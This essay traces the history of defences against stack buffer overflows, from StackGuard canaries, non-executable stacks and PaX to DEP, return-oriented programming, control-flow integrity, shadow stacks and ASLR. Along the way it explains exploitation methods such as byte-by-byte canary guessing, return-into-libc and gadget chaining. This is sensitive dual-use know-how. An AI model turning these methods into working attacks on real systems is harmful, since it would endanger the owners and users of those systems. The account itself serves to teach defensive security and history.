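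The events of 1995 are a partial test of what open publication can achieve, because Lopatic posted his exploit program, explained it and compared it to the worm. Within eleven days NCSA had a patch and CERT had an advisory, and one Bugtraq subscriber praised full disclosure. Lopatic joked that such speed might mean the response teams had been withholding the information. Disclosure clearly worked, but it produced a patch for only one function. The more general proposals in the discussion were for safer routines and tighter limits within the server, and none of them was a defence for programs in general.

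Shostack could fairly reply that a single exploit is not a tutorial. Once a magazine had published the steps from crash to root prompt, vendors who had dismissed overflows as mere crashes could no longer do so with much confidence.

Attackers could follow the same steps, and Shostack accepted that the tutorial had caused a "massive and unfortunate rise" in attacks. He argued that the rise was temporary, because about ten years later the defences were widespread and stack-smashing attacks had become hard to find. The reader who objected that the damage grew after the tutorial also wanted to count the work of writing and installing patches, but neither of them offered figures. The jump from 6 advisories to 18 is consistent with serious harm, but some of those flaws were already known, and there is no record of how many of the others came from people following Aleph One's tutorial.

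A different case better supports Shostack's broader point about secrecy. Another of his readers recalled that Steve Bellovin once held back a paper on a weakness in the system that translates internet names into addresses, for fear of helping attackers. Attackers learned of the weakness anyway, and the delay probably held up the defences. The overflow technique, by contrast, was already in print before the tutorial made it far easier to use. The tutorial helped attackers immediately, while defenders still had to build their defences.

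## Stack canaries

By late 1997, administrators who wanted to keep privileged programs safe had to install patches as soon as they came out, often several times a month. Cowan and colleagues designed StackGuard to make patching less urgent, so that developers could fix a flaw in the next regular release. But when Cowan announced the tool on Bugtraq on 18 December 1997, he still recommended keeping privileged software up to date, because StackGuard was a first release. The StackGuard paper followed at the USENIX Security conference in January 1998.

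StackGuard is a modified version of gcc, the usual C compiler on Linux. Anyone who has a program's source code can recompile it unchanged with StackGuard, and the resulting program checks its own return addresses.

### How the check works

A compiler adds standard instructions at the start and end of each function to set up and remove its stack frame. Cowan and colleagues extended the starting instructions to place an extra value on the stack just below the return address. They called this value a canary, after the birds that Welsh miners took underground to warn them of gas. Before the function uses the return address, added instructions at the end compare the canary with a copy kept elsewhere in memory. If the two differ, the program prints an error message and halts instead of returning from the function.

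In the earlier example of a 16-byte buffer on a 64-bit machine, an 8-byte canary changes the layout as follows.

| Bytes of the input | Where they land |
|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | The buffer |
| 17 to 24 | The saved frame pointer |
| 25 to 32 | The canary |
| 33 to 40 | The return address |

With the canary in place, a 32-byte input that would have replaced the return address overwrites the canary instead, and the program halts. To replace the return address, the attacker now needs a 40-byte input in which bytes 25 to 32 match the canary. A 20-byte input still damages the saved frame pointer without triggering the check, because it doesn't reach the canary.

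The method assumes that nobody can change the return address without also changing the canary. Cowan and colleagues acknowledged that this is false in general, since a stray pointer can alter any location in memory. It is true of an ordinary overflow, which writes consecutive bytes at ascending addresses and must overwrite the canary to reach the return address.

The canary also has to be hard to guess, because an attacker who knew it could include it in the input. StackGuard therefore generated random canaries each time the program started, one for each function.

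The changes to gcc came to fewer than 100 lines. The called function does all the extra work, so protected code can use unprotected libraries and vice versa.

Cowan and colleagues defended the destination of an overflow instead of its source because they conjectured that the data worth attacking is a smaller set than the data an attacker can reach, and so easier to defend. They planned to protect function pointers next.

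Cowan (1999) wrote in January that his group had been working on an equivalent of StackGuard for the heap since March 1998, and that it was much harder to build than StackGuard. The return address is unusually easy to guard because the compiler can determine exactly where it is and when the program will use it. A function pointer can be anywhere in memory, and the program may read it at almost any time.

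### Eight programs and their exploits

Cowan and colleagues wanted to know whether StackGuard would stop attacks on undiscovered flaws. As a substitute for attacks on such flaws, they collected existing exploits for eight programs. They installed each vulnerable program with root privileges (or, for the web page counter wwwcount, the web server's privileges) and attacked it, then rebuilt it with StackGuard and repeated the attack. They did not change any program's source code, and the compiler had no information about the flaws.

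"StackGuard: Automatic Adaptive Detection and Prevention of Buffer-Overflow Attacks" reports tests of two versions of StackGuard. One used canaries, and the other used MemGuard, which makes the return address read-only while the function is running.

| Program | Without StackGuard | With canaries | With MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| dip 3.3.7n | Root shell | Halts | Halts |
| elm 2.4 | Root shell | Halts | Halts |
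| Perl 5.003 | Root shell | Halts irregularly | Root shell |
| Samba | Root shell | Halts | Halts |
| SuperProbe | Root shell | Halts irregularly | Halts |
| umount 2.5k with libc 5.3.12 | Root shell | Halts | Halts |
| wwwcount 2.3 | Shell with the web server's rights | Halts | Halts |
| zgv 2.7 | Root shell | Halts | Halts |

The file server Samba and wwwcount matter most here because their flaws became public after Cowan and colleagues had developed the compiler. The researchers therefore could not have fitted the tool to them, even unintentionally. A patch written before the flaws were announced would have helped only by luck.

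Two programs is a small sample. Cowan and colleagues wanted more, but CERT and similar organisations were reluctant to release exploits, and vulnerable source code became hard to find once a corrected version had replaced it. Both attacks used the familiar method of overwriting a return address, so they show that StackGuard could stop a known kind of attack on an unknown flaw, but not that it could stop an unknown kind of attack.

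According to Cowan and colleagues, most existing exploits also relied so heavily on the exact layout of the stack that any change in how the compiler arranged function calls would defeat them. Adding a canary is such a change, so an exploit could fail even if the canary check did nothing. For example, neither the SuperProbe exploit nor the Perl exploit touched a return address; the Perl exploit overwrote global data. Both failed at first only because StackGuard had changed the memory layout, and adjusted versions of both produced a root shell despite the canaries.

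The canaries therefore reliably stopped six of the eight attacks. MemGuard stopped seven, because in SuperProbe a return address happened to lie in the path of the overflow. (Cowan and colleagues also write that both versions stopped every attack they studied, but their own table shows that MemGuard did not stop the one on Perl.)

### What protection cost in speed

To measure how much a canary slows function calls, Cowan and colleagues wrote a program that added one to a counter 500 million times and ran it on a 200 MHz Pentium. The program took 15.1 seconds with the addition written directly into the loop, 35.1 seconds with the addition in a function, and 60.2 seconds with a canary in that function. The function calls therefore took 20.0 seconds, and the canary added 25.1 seconds to them, an overhead of 125 percent. Two slightly larger functions had overheads of 69 and 80 percent. A canary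 adds the same seven instructions however long the function is, so the percentage overhead is smaller in functions that do more work.

Cowan and colleagues then timed two real programs: `ctags`, which indexes C source code, and the gcc compiler itself, rebuilt with StackGuard. The table gives elapsed times in seconds.

| Task | Unprotected | Canaries | MemGuard, registers | MemGuard, pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
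| `ctags`, 78 files | 0.55 | 0.99 | 6.84 | 255.1 |
| `ctags`, 1,163 files | 10.2 | 14.5 | 115.0 | 3,728 |
| gcc, compiling `ctags` | 1.83 | 1.96 | 5.76 | 96.2 |

Canaries slowed `ctags` by 80 percent on the small job and 42 percent on the large one, but gcc by only 7 percent, because gcc does more computing per function call. Cowan and colleagues considered this acceptable, since only privileged programs needed protection and most of those used little processor time. Busy web servers were an obvious exception, but the group later tested Apache and found no slowdown beyond ordinary variation.

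MemGuard was much slower because processors can only make whole pages of memory read-only, and a page of the stack holds many variables besides the return address. Each legitimate write to one of those variables triggered an interruption and took about 1,800 times as long as usual. A faster version used four of the Pentium's debugging registers, each of which can watch one address. It protected only the four most recent return addresses but stopped the same attacks in the tests.

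MemGuard has no secret value for an attacker to guess, but it is slower than the canary version. Cowan and colleagues therefore proposed using the canary version by default and restarting a program under MemGuard after an attack. An attacker could keep the service slow by repeating the attack, but could not get in by guessing the canary.

### Newsham's objection

Tim Newsham answered Cowan's announcement the next day. Besides the general objection that StackGuard protects only the return address, Newsham gave three examples of programs that would remain vulnerable:

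- A program notes which user started it, works as root for a while, then uses the note to return to that user's rights. An overflow that changes the note lets the user keep greater powers.
- A program stores a value at a location given by a pointer. An overflow that changes both the pointer and the value lets an attacker write four bytes anywhere in memory.
- A program assembles a command in one buffer and reads a user's name into another. An overflow of the name changes the command that the program then runs.

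The second example is the most damaging to StackGuard, because the attacker can aim the pointer at the return address. The program then overwrites the address directly and leaves the canary intact.

Newsham also described how a program might reveal its canary. If an attacker fills a buffer right up to the canary, leaving no zero byte to mark the end of the text, and the program then displays the buffer, it will display the canary too. The attacker can then include the correct value in a second overflow. A flaw that reveals memory contents to an attacker in this way is called an information leak.

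He considered MemGuard much safer but doubted that many people would accept its slowness in large programs such as `sendmail`. He wanted programmers to fix the original errors. He found generic protections "hacky" but accepted that they would reduce the number of attacks and "buy time until attackers get more sophisticated".

Cowan agreed that code without overflows would be better, but people were reporting new overflows as often as ever. In the meantime, StackGuard would stop many existing and future attacks. It would also tell administrators when somebody tried to overwrite a return address, so they could report or fix the flaw.

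He thought guessing was hopeless because the canary had 32 bits and changed every time the program restarted. He wrote that the chance of success would approach one with four billion attempts. Another subscriber, who signed as Kragen, corrected the arithmetic. Each attempt faces a new canary, so it fails with probability 1 − 1/2³² regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that 2³² attempts all fail is (1 − 1/2³²)^(2³²), which is almost exactly 1/e, or about 37 percent. An attacker who made that many attempts, over four billion, would therefore have only a 63 percent chance of success.

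That calculation assumes truly random canaries. Newsham pointed out that an attacker who learned one canary might be able to calculate the others, because they all came from the same predictable computation. He added that the program kept its canaries in a table in memory, which an overflow in global data might overwrite entirely with a value the attacker had chosen. Cowan conceded both points. The first release had used an ordinary random number routine seeded with the time of day. He welcomed a better source of randomness and proposed to make the table read-only.

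Newsham was right about what StackGuard left exposed, and Cowan had never denied it. They disagreed about whether partial protection was worth having. Programmers had kept making the same mistake for nine years after the Morris worm, so Cowan had the better case for using StackGuard at once. But most later work on canaries addressed the kinds of weaknesses Newsham had listed.

### Better canaries

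StackGuard's developers later added the terminator canary, which relies on its byte values instead of secrecy. It consists of four values that C routines commonly treat as the end of their input: zero, carriage return, line feed and −1. An attacker who knows the canary still cannot use `strcpy` to write it and continue to the return address, because `strcpy` stops copying at the zero. But some routines copy a given number of bytes regardless of their values, and a known canary does not protect against overflows through those routines.

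Linux combines the two ideas. In *random,stackprotect*, Van Riel (2017) changed the Linux kernel so that on 64-bit machines the first byte of the canary is zero and the other seven are random. String functions stop at a zero byte, so they can't read the canary, which blocks the leak Newsham had described, or write it, even if the attacker has learned its value. The change reduces the number of random bits from 64 to 56. Van Riel did not apply it to 32-bit machines, where only 24 random bits would remain.

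A third kind of canary defends against Newsham's misdirected pointer. The function combines a random number with the return address using exclusive-or and stores the result as the canary. Before returning, it repeats the calculation. If an attacker has changed the return address, the new result won't match the stored canary, even if the overflow never touched the canary. This method does not protect function pointers or other variables.

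### Moving the variables

*ProPolice* (Etoh and Yoda, 2000), from IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo, changed the order of the stack frame. It put the canary below the saved frame pointer, so in the 16-byte example the canary takes up bytes 17 to 24 and the frame pointer moves to bytes 25 to 32. The check then covers the frame pointer as well as the return address, which matters because an attacker who controls the frame pointer can make the calling function take its own return address from a false stack frame.

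ProPolice also places character arrays next to the canary, with pointers and other variables below them. An overflow runs upwards, so it overwrites the canary and not the pointers. If the caller has passed in a function pointer, which would normally lie above the buffer, ProPolice copies it below the buffer and uses the copy.

This protects the note of the user's identity and the pointer in Newsham's first two examples, because both end up below the buffer. It does not reliably prevent the third attack, in which one character array overflows into another. Etoh and Yoda noted that ProPolice also cannot move a pointer that sits beside a character array in the same structure, a group of variables that the programmer has declared as a unit, because C fixes the order of the items inside a structure.

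Etoh and Yoda tested ProPolice against exploits for four programs, and it detected all four attacks. One targeted SuperProbe, where an adjusted exploit had bypassed StackGuard's canaries. Another targeted Perl 5.003. A Perl exploit had also bypassed StackGuard by changing global data, which ProPolice does not protect either. Etoh and Yoda classed the one they tested as an attack on the return address, so it was apparently a different exploit.

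ProPolice reduces the slowdown by leaving the canary out of functions that have no character arrays, on the assumption that only those arrays overflow. In Perl, only 54 of 9,590 functions had such an array. In the standard C library, which had the highest share of the seven programs examined, 106 of 719 did. On a small function written to show the worst case, ProPolice added 8 percent to the running time. It slowed a set of Perl benchmarks by 4 percent and `ctags` by 1 percent, compared with 8 and 3 percent for StackGuard. The StackGuard figure for `ctags` is far lower than in the 1998 tests, probably because the program spent much of this test waiting for the disk.

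In *gcc stack-smashing protector (for gcc-2.95.3)*, Etoh (May 2001) offered the design to gcc's developers as an option named `-fstack-protector`. He had already used it to build all of FreeBSD 4.2, including the kernel, and a version of Red Hat Linux 6.2. Both systems detected recent exploits against `bind`, which looks up internet names, and `ntpd`, which sets clocks. OpenBSD reported in a slide that a system with the check in every function took 1.3 percent longer to compile its own software. The only programs that stopped working had exploitable bugs.

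### Which functions get a canary

gcc eventually adopted a version of `-fstack-protector` rewritten by Red Hat engineers and released it in gcc 4.1. By default, it protects functions that have a character array of at least 8 bytes or reserve a variable amount of stack space at run time. It therefore protects the function with the 16-byte buffer, but not one whose only array holds 4 characters or 100 integers.

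This is a weakness because arrays of numbers can overflow too. A program may read a count from its input and then copy that many numbers into an array that is too small. The separate option `-fstack-protector-all` puts a canary in every function, including many where no overflow can occur.

In 2012 Google engineers wrote a compromise, `-fstack-protector-strong`, which appeared in gcc 4.9. It protects any function that has a local array of any type or size, or that takes the address of a local variable. Cowan and colleagues had proposed almost the same rule in 1998. They reasoned that an overflow has to start from an array, which C handles as an address, so an overflow cannot begin in a function that never takes the address of a local variable.

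### Exception handlers on Windows

Microsoft added a canary, which it called a cookie, to its C compiler under the option `/GS` and used it in Windows Server 2003. Within months, *Defeating the Stack Based Buffer Overflow Prevention Mechanism of Microsoft Windows 2003* (Litchfield, 2003) described several ways around it. The announcement, *Windows 2003 Server* (Litchfield, 2003), described earlier methods as working only in highly specific situations and the new ones as generic.

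Corelan's *Exploit writing tutorial part 6* (2009) notes that an attacker using Litchfield's methods did not have to guess the cookie. The best known of these methods used exception handlers, pieces of code that run when a program hits an error. On 32-bit Windows, programs kept the addresses of these handlers on the stack. An overflow could overwrite the cookie, the return address and then a handler's address. If the program hit an error before the function finished, Windows ran the code at the false address, and the function never checked the cookie.

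The cookie worked as designed, but it guarded only one of the places where the program read an address from the stack. Microsoft responded by making Windows check a handler's address against a list of legitimate handlers stored in the program. This helped only in programs and libraries that contained such a list. By September 2005, according to *Buffer Underruns, DEP, ASLR and improving the Exploitation Prevention Mechanisms (XPMs)* (Litchfield, 2005), Microsoft had refined its protections as researchers found weaknesses and had extended them to Windows XP.

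### Guessing one byte at a time

A 64-bit Linux canary has seven unknown bytes, or 56 bits, so it has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who had to guess the whole canary at once would need more than a million years to try half of them at a thousand attempts per second.

Many servers make the canary far easier to guess. For reliability, a main process creates worker processes to handle requests and replaces any that crash. On Linux it usually does this with `fork`, which copies the main process, including its canary, so every replacement has the same canary as the worker that crashed. This breaks Cowan's assumption that the canary changes after each failed guess.

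*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay et al., 2014) explains how attackers exploit this. The attacker sends an input just long enough to overwrite one unknown byte of the canary with a guess. If the guess is wrong, the worker crashes and the connection closes. If it is right, the canary is unchanged and the server keeps running. After at most 256 attempts, the attacker knows that byte and can start on the next. The whole canary takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts, and about 900 on average. At a thousand attempts per second, that takes less than two seconds.

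The difference arises because the attacker can confirm each byte separately, so the maximum number of attempts is the sum of the possibilities for the seven bytes instead of their product. Making the canary longer would hardly help, because each additional byte requires at most 256 more attempts.

The technique was already well known in 2014, when Bittau and colleagues extended it to other values on the stack. The attacker must control exactly where the overflow ends, so the technique fails if the server adds a closing zero to the input. The attacker must also reach the same server each time, which can be difficult if a site spreads its visitors over many machines.

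Bittau and colleagues recommend starting each replacement worker as a new program, with a new canary. What the attacker learns about one byte is then useless after the next crash, and each attempt again has a one in 2⁵⁶ chance of success. Windows servers already behave this way because Windows has no equivalent of `fork`. Bittau and colleagues also suggest giving each request its own canary and restoring the old one afterwards.

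Some systems slow the attacker down instead. One set of Linux security patches delays the replacement of a crashed worker by 30 seconds, which stretches 1,792 attempts to about 15 hours. An administrator would probably notice, but at a small site an attack might run overnight unnoticed. The delay also lets an attacker keep the service down by crashing a worker occasionally.

Changing the canary does not help if the overflow skips it. One target in *Hacking Blind* was the MySQL database server with yaSSL, a flawed encryption library. The server restarted as a new program after every crash, so its canary changed. But yaSSL miscalculated a pointer, and one of the three ways to exploit this flaw changed the return address without touching the canary. In 1998, Cowan and colleagues had foreseen that an overflow might skip the canary, but expected such flaws to be rare and hard to exploit.

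## Making data memory non-executable

An overflow that skips the canary, or that changes a function pointer instead of the return address, can still make a program run instructions in the attacker's input. Making data memory non-executable prevents this, as it did on Multics and the Burroughs B5000, but the Intel processors in most personal computers of the 1990s could not mark individual pages of memory as non-executable.

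### Page permissions

An operating system allocates memory in pages, which are usually 4,096 bytes long on Intel processors. For each page, it keeps a table entry that the processor uses to find the page and check what a program may do with it. Unix defines separate permissions for reading, writing and executing a page. A stack page must be readable and writable, while a page of program code must be readable and executable.

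Theo de Raadt (2003), the founder of OpenBSD, wrote in *recent security changes in openbsd* that the Unix systems he knew handled read and write permissions correctly but mostly let programs execute any page they could read. He blamed poorly written memory management on some machines and inadequate hardware on others. The hardware was at fault on 32-bit x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, which according to PaX had no direct way to mark a page as executable or non-executable. A page-table entry had one bit that allowed writing and another that reserved the page for the kernel, but none for execution.

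### Solar Designer's patch

The x86 processor had an older mechanism, segmentation, which worked on large ranges of addresses called segments. The processor fetched instructions through the code segment and read and wrote data through the data segment. Linux gave both segments the same 3 gigabytes, so segmentation did not stop the processor from executing instructions stored in data memory.

In April 1997, the Russian security specialist Alexander Peslyak, under the pseudonym Solar Designer, released *Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission* (Solar Designer, 1997), which shortened the code segment to 2.75 gigabytes. The stack grew down from the top of a program's 3-gigabyte address space, so it lay in the last quarter of a gigabyte, outside the shortened segment. Programs could still read and write there, but the processor would no longer fetch instructions from it. If a function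 returned to attack code on the stack, the processor raised a fault and the kernel ended the program.

Because the change was in the kernel, it covered every program on the machine without recompiling any of them, which StackGuard could not do. Openwall, the project through which Solar Designer later maintained the patch, reports a small performance difference in benchmarks of one kernel function and no measurable difference in real applications.

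But some legitimate programs did run code on the stack, most commonly because of signals. The kernel sends a program a signal when, for instance, another program it started has finished. The kernel interrupts the program, runs a function called a signal handler, and then has to regain control, which Linux did by putting a few instructions on the stack. David Miller, a kernel developer, objected that practically every Linux program therefore needed an executable stack. Theodore Ts'o (1997) replied in *non-executable stack* that he had thought so too until he looked at the patch, which made a temporary exception for signal handlers. It restored the full code segment while a handler ran, so an overflow inside a handler was still exploitable. In later versions, the kernel instead put a deliberately invalid address on the stack. When the handler returned to that address, the kernel recognised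 the fault and took over.

The other exception was for trampolines. gcc lets programmers define one function inside another, which standard C does not. If the program passes the inner function's address elsewhere, gcc's compiled code writes a trampoline onto the stack at run time, a short piece of code that connects the inner function to the outer one's variables. Solar Designer added support for trampolines a day after his first message, in *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec*. The patched kernel checked which instruction had caused the fault. Programs normally enter a trampoline with a call instruction, but an exploit that has overwritten a return address enters the stack with a return instruction. If the instruction was a return, the kernel ended the program. Otherwise it made the stack executable for the rest of that program's run.

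An attack that changed a function pointer used a call instruction, so it passed this test. Solar Designer knew of one example, his own exploit for SuperProbe. Changing that program's function pointer also bypassed StackGuard's canaries. The version he released on 14 May, in *Non-executable stack*, added a log of attempted exploits and a flag to exempt individual programs.

The non-executable stack never became part of the standard Linux kernel in this form. One reason Openwall gives is that the patch might create a false sense of security, leading an administrator to leave a known hole open. The patch was meant for flaws nobody had found yet. In its instructions, Openwall calls the patch "by no means a complete solution" and tells users to fix every flaw they know about.

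### Running the library instead of injected code

Solar Designer had warned in his first message that a program might already contain code an attacker could use. Nearly every program loads the C library, which includes `system`, a function that runs any command passed to it. An attacker can replace the return address with the address of `system`. On 32-bit x86, functions read their arguments from the stack, just beyond the return address, so the same overflow can supply the command. When the faulty function returns, the processor runs `system` as if the program had called it.

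Return-into-libc is a code-reuse attack. It redirects the program to code already in memory instead of injecting new code, so it requires every condition of the classic attack except executable data.

Solar Designer conceded this on 6 June 1997 in *Non-executable stack patch*, a message to other kernel developers, but argued that the patch was still useful because the attacker had to know exactly which version of the library the target used. The addresses differed between versions. An attacker with an account on the machine could look them up, but one attacking over the network had to guess, and a wrong guess would crash the program. An attacker using a malicious web page might get only one try, since few people would go back to a page that had crashed their browser.

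An attacker could also have used code already in the program to switch the protection off. The far return, a one-byte instruction found in almost any program, loads a new code segment along with a new address, so it could have restored the full segment and jumped to the stack in one step. Solar Designer prevented this by running programs at an intermediate privilege level that made the switch a privileged operation, although he disliked this solution.

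On 10 August he published two return-into-libc exploits and a defence in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*. He thanked Pavel Machek in particular for the earlier discussion of the method. The defence loaded libraries at addresses that contained a zero byte. Since `strcpy` stops at a zero, an attacker could write the library's address but nothing after it, and so could not supply the command. The terminator canary works on the same principle and has the same weakness.

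Rafal Wojtczuk published a way around this defence in January 1998. A program's own code contains entry points for the library functions it uses, and the addresses of these entry points had no zero byte. Wojtczuk returned into the entry point for `strcpy` and copied the attack code into another data area. He could run it there because the patch had made only the stack non-executable.

In his reply, Solar Designer praised the idea and explained why he had left other data executable. The boundary between code and data differed from program to program, so each program would have needed its own segment limit, but Linux kept a single set of segment settings for all of them. Also, more programs generated code in the heap than on the stack. He ended by saying that the patch could be bypassed, that there was still a reason to use it, and that users should fix known overflows anyway.

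### Protecting every page

x86 systems needed an execute permission for each page to stop Wojtczuk's attack. In May 2000 a Bugtraq contributor, quoted by Nate Eldredge, called this impossible on x86. The PaX developers wrote their first design document that August and started work on a Linux version on 1 October.

Their method made use of a cache. It would be slow to look up a page's table entry at every access, so the processor keeps recent entries in a small store called a translation lookaside buffer. From the Pentium on, Intel processors had two of these, one for instructions and one for data. PaX made them disagree about data pages:

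1. The kernel marks each data page as reserved for itself, so a program's first attempt to use the page causes a fault.
2. The kernel compares the address that caused the fault with the address of the current instruction. If they are the same, the processor was trying to fetch an instruction from the page, and the kernel ends the program.
3. If they differ, the program was only reading or writing data. The kernel briefly opens the page, reads from it so that the data buffer stores an entry that permits access, and closes the page again.

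Later reads and writes use the stored entry and run at normal speed. If a program tries to execute the page, the instruction buffer has no entry for it, so the processor goes back to the table and causes a fault. The idea came from plex86, a virtualisation project that had tested it in July 1999 with the help of internet users.

The slowdown depends on how often entries drop out of the data buffer, because the kernel then has to load them again. PaX's developers measured the worst case with a program that wrote to 257 pages in turn, one more than the largest buffers could hold, and it took 35.9 seconds instead of 6.2. Compiling the Linux kernel, a more typical job, took less than 5 to 8 percent longer. The developers later added a second method based on segmentation, which avoided the extra faults but halved the address space available to each program.

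Marking pages non-executable does not stop an attacker who can reuse existing code to change the markings. PaX therefore also blocked attempts to make a writable page executable later. This restriction broke programs that generate code as they run, so administrators could relax it for individual programs.

Critics often dismissed non-executable stacks because return-into-libc still worked. PaX's designers replied that the same reasoning would rule out a defence against return-into-libc, since an attacker could go back to injecting code. Judging each defence separately would mean rejecting both, although together they would stop both attacks. This is a good argument for combining defences, but only to the extent that they cover the available attacks. PaX's designers recognised that an attacker could also leave the code and its order of execution unchanged and alter only the data, as with the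 login flag in early Unix.

OpenBSD's developers named their version W^X, pronounced "W xor X", for the rule that no page of memory should be writable and executable at the same time. The tables that ordinary programs used to find library functions broke this rule, so the developers moved them into separate memory. When de Raadt described the change on 30 January 2003, only the text editor Emacs had needed a workaround.

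OpenBSD 3.3, announced on 30 April in *OpenBSD 3.3 released* (Miller, 2003), applied W^X to four kinds of processor that had an execute permission for each page, but not to the x86. Version 3.4 added x86 support on 1 November. *OpenBSD 3.4 Released* (Unangst, 2003) called this version of W^X a "best effort" because it still relied on the code segment's limit. The developers rearranged programs so that code and data lay on opposite sides of that limit. W^X was also less strict than PaX. De Raadt explained in August 2003 that it applied by default until a program asked for memory that was both writable and executable.

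New hardware made these workarounds unnecessary. AMD's 64-bit x86 processors, which went on sale in April 2003, had a no-execute (NX) bit in each page table entry. Intel also adopted it. Linux could use the NX bit on 64-bit systems, although in May 2003 the kernel developer H. Peter Anvin wrote that it was apparently switched off by default because of a bug. In June 2004, Ingo Molnar (2004) offered a patch that added NX support to 32-bit Linux kernels. A colleague had already built the patch into the Fedora Core 2 kernel.

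Microsoft followed in August 2004 with Data Execution Prevention (DEP), part of Windows XP Service Pack 2. Until then, Windows programs could run code from memory they had requested only for reading and writing, according to Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009). DEP included two protections, described in Microsoft's *How to Configure Memory Protection in Windows XP SP2*. Hardware-enforced DEP used the NX bit. Software-enforced DEP also worked on older processors, but it only checked exception handlers and did not stop data from running as code. PaX's home page lists DEP as PaX's method put into Windows "four years late and relying on special CPU support".

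### Return-oriented programming

Return-into-libc seemed to limit attackers to calling whole functions one after another, so removing or restricting the most dangerous library functions looked like a possible defense. On 64-bit x86, programs also pass a function's first few arguments in registers, small storage cells inside the processor that an overflow cannot write to directly. Attackers got around this by reusing fragments of functions that move values from the stack into registers.

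In 2007 Hovav Shacham generalised these methods into return-oriented programming. It uses gadgets, which are short instruction sequences already in memory that end in a return. A return instruction takes an address from the top of the stack, jumps to it, and moves on to the next stack entry. If an overflow has filled the stack with a list of gadget addresses, the return at the end of each gadget starts the next one. The list works as a program in which each gadget is a single instruction. Some gadgets change the processor's position in the list, so the attack can repeat steps or choose between them.

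Code for x86 contains many gadgets that no programmer intended. Instructions vary in length and can start at any byte, so a jump into the middle of one makes the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction. The return instruction is a single byte, C3 in hexadecimal, which also occurs inside other instructions, such as in a number.

Shacham used code in the C library to build gadgets for memory access, arithmetic, logic, branches and requests to the kernel. Together these are Turing-complete, so they can express any computation a computer can perform, given enough memory. He proved this by construction for the library he examined. His broader claim, that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough gadgets, is well supported but not proven. Removing functions such as `system` would not stop the attack, because it does not need to call any complete function.

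Other researchers adapted the technique to processors with different instruction sets. Checkoway and colleagues then showed on x86 and Arm that sequences ending in other kinds of jump could replace those ending in returns, so a defence that checked only for suspicious returns would miss such attacks.

Attackers seldom need to do arbitrary computation with gadgets. Where the system allows it, a few gadgets can make a page of injected code executable, and the attacker can then run that code directly. But the attacker has to know where the gadgets are, which is why DEP came to be usually combined with ASLR.

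### Restricting where a program may jump

Return-oriented programming makes a program follow paths that its own code does not contain. Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed a defence against this in 2005, two years before Shacham's work. Under control-flow integrity (CFI), a tool works out in advance where each jump, call and return may go, and labels those destinations. When the program calculates a destination at run time, added instructions check its label before the program goes there. Jumps to fixed destinations need no check as long as nobody can alter the code. CFI also needs non-executable data, because an attacker could otherwise inject code with a valid label.

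Control-flow integrity (CFI) only approximates the correct destinations. If fifty places in a program call the same function, a basic version of CFI allows the function to return to any of them, so an attacker can choose the wrong one. A version with fewer kinds of label is simpler and usually faster but gives the attacker more destinations to choose from. Data-only attacks pass every check because the program never leaves a permitted path. In the original tests, CFI slowed programs by about 16 percent on average and 45 percent at worst, which was too much for most vendors.

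The versions of control-flow integrity now in wide use have less overhead and check less. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard, in Windows since 2014, checks that a call through a function pointer goes to the start of a known function, but it does not check returns. Android has used a stricter check in its kernel since 2018, which also requires the function to have the expected type. Recent Arm processors can require certain jumps to land on a marker instruction. Only about 1 percent of the instructions in typical code are markers, so this requirement rules out most gadgets with little overhead.

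In 2025 and 2026, some form of control-flow integrity (CFI) is common in Windows, Android's kernel and major browsers. But developers have to build each program with it, and many ordinary Linux programs still run without it.

### A second copy of the return address

Shadow stacks protect the returns that CFI handles poorly. At each call, the program or the processor saves a second copy of the return address on a separate stack. When the function ends, it compares the two copies and stops the program if they differ. Unlike a canary, a shadow stack has no secret value to leak, and it detects a changed return address however the attacker changed it. It stops attacks that begin with a false return address but does not protect function pointers or other data, so it works best alongside CFI.

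Software shadow stacks typically slow programs by 3 to 10 percent, and an attacker who can write anywhere in memory may be able to change the second copy of a return address too. Intel and AMD have built shadow stacks into processors since 2020. These processors keep the second copy in pages that ordinary write instructions cannot change, and the slowdown is usually small.

Software has been slower to use the hardware. Windows supports it for programs that their developers have marked as compatible, including the main browsers. The Linux kernel added support for ordinary programs in 2023, but the standard C library's early 2024 release still left it off by default. A program and all its libraries have to be compatible, and software that deliberately rearranges its own stack may need changes. A program running on a recent processor in 2025 or 2026 may therefore lack a shadow stack, and on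 Linux it probably does.

Arm processors offer pointer authentication, which protects the return address without a second copy. The processor calculates a short cryptographic signature from the address, a secret key and a value such as the current stack position, and stores it in the spare bits of the 64-bit address. It checks the signature before the function returns. Apple has used pointer authentication in its processors since the A12 in 2018, and Linux also supports it. In 2022, researchers at MIT published PACMAN, an attack that can test guesses at a signature without the crash that normally follows a wrong guess.

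## Randomising where code and data are loaded

Return-into-libc and return-oriented programming both require the address of code already in memory. Machines running the same version of a program or library usually loaded its code at the same addresses, so an attacker could look them up in another copy. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 database servers with the same code. In July 2001, PaX's developers introduced address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which changes the addresses every time a program starts.

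### What PaX moves

PaX's design document, which PaX last updated in March 2003, divides a program's memory into three areas:

- the program's own code and data, with the heap after them
- the shared libraries, along with files and large blocks of memory that the program requests
- the stack

When a program starts, the kernel draws three random numbers and shifts each area by one of them. Everything in an area moves together, so the distances within it stay the same. The layout then stays fixed until the program ends. PaX's developers considered moving a running program infeasible, because a compiled program no longer contains all the information needed to correct the addresses it has stored.

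An address on 32-bit x86 has 32 bits, but PaX randomised only some of them. The lowest 12 give the position within a 4,096-byte page, and the kernel can only move whole pages. PaX kept the top 4 fixed because changing them would fragment the address space that programs need for large blocks. The remaining 16 bits gave the program and the libraries 65,536 possible positions each. The stack had 24 random bits because it does not have to start on a page boundary.

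An attacker who guesses the wrong position usually crashes the program. The memory in use is only a small part of the range where the kernel can place it, so a wrong address is probably unmapped. Accessing an unmapped address makes the processor raise a fault, and the kernel ends the program. If the address contains code, it is rarely the code the attacker wanted.

### How many guesses an attacker needs

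With n random bits, there are 2ⁿ equally likely positions. If the layout stays the same between attempts, the attacker can rule out each position after trying it, so finding the right one takes an average of (2ⁿ + 1)/2 attempts, or about 2ⁿ⁻¹. If the system picks a new layout after each attempt, a wrong guess doesn't rule out any positions. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the average is 2ⁿ attempts.

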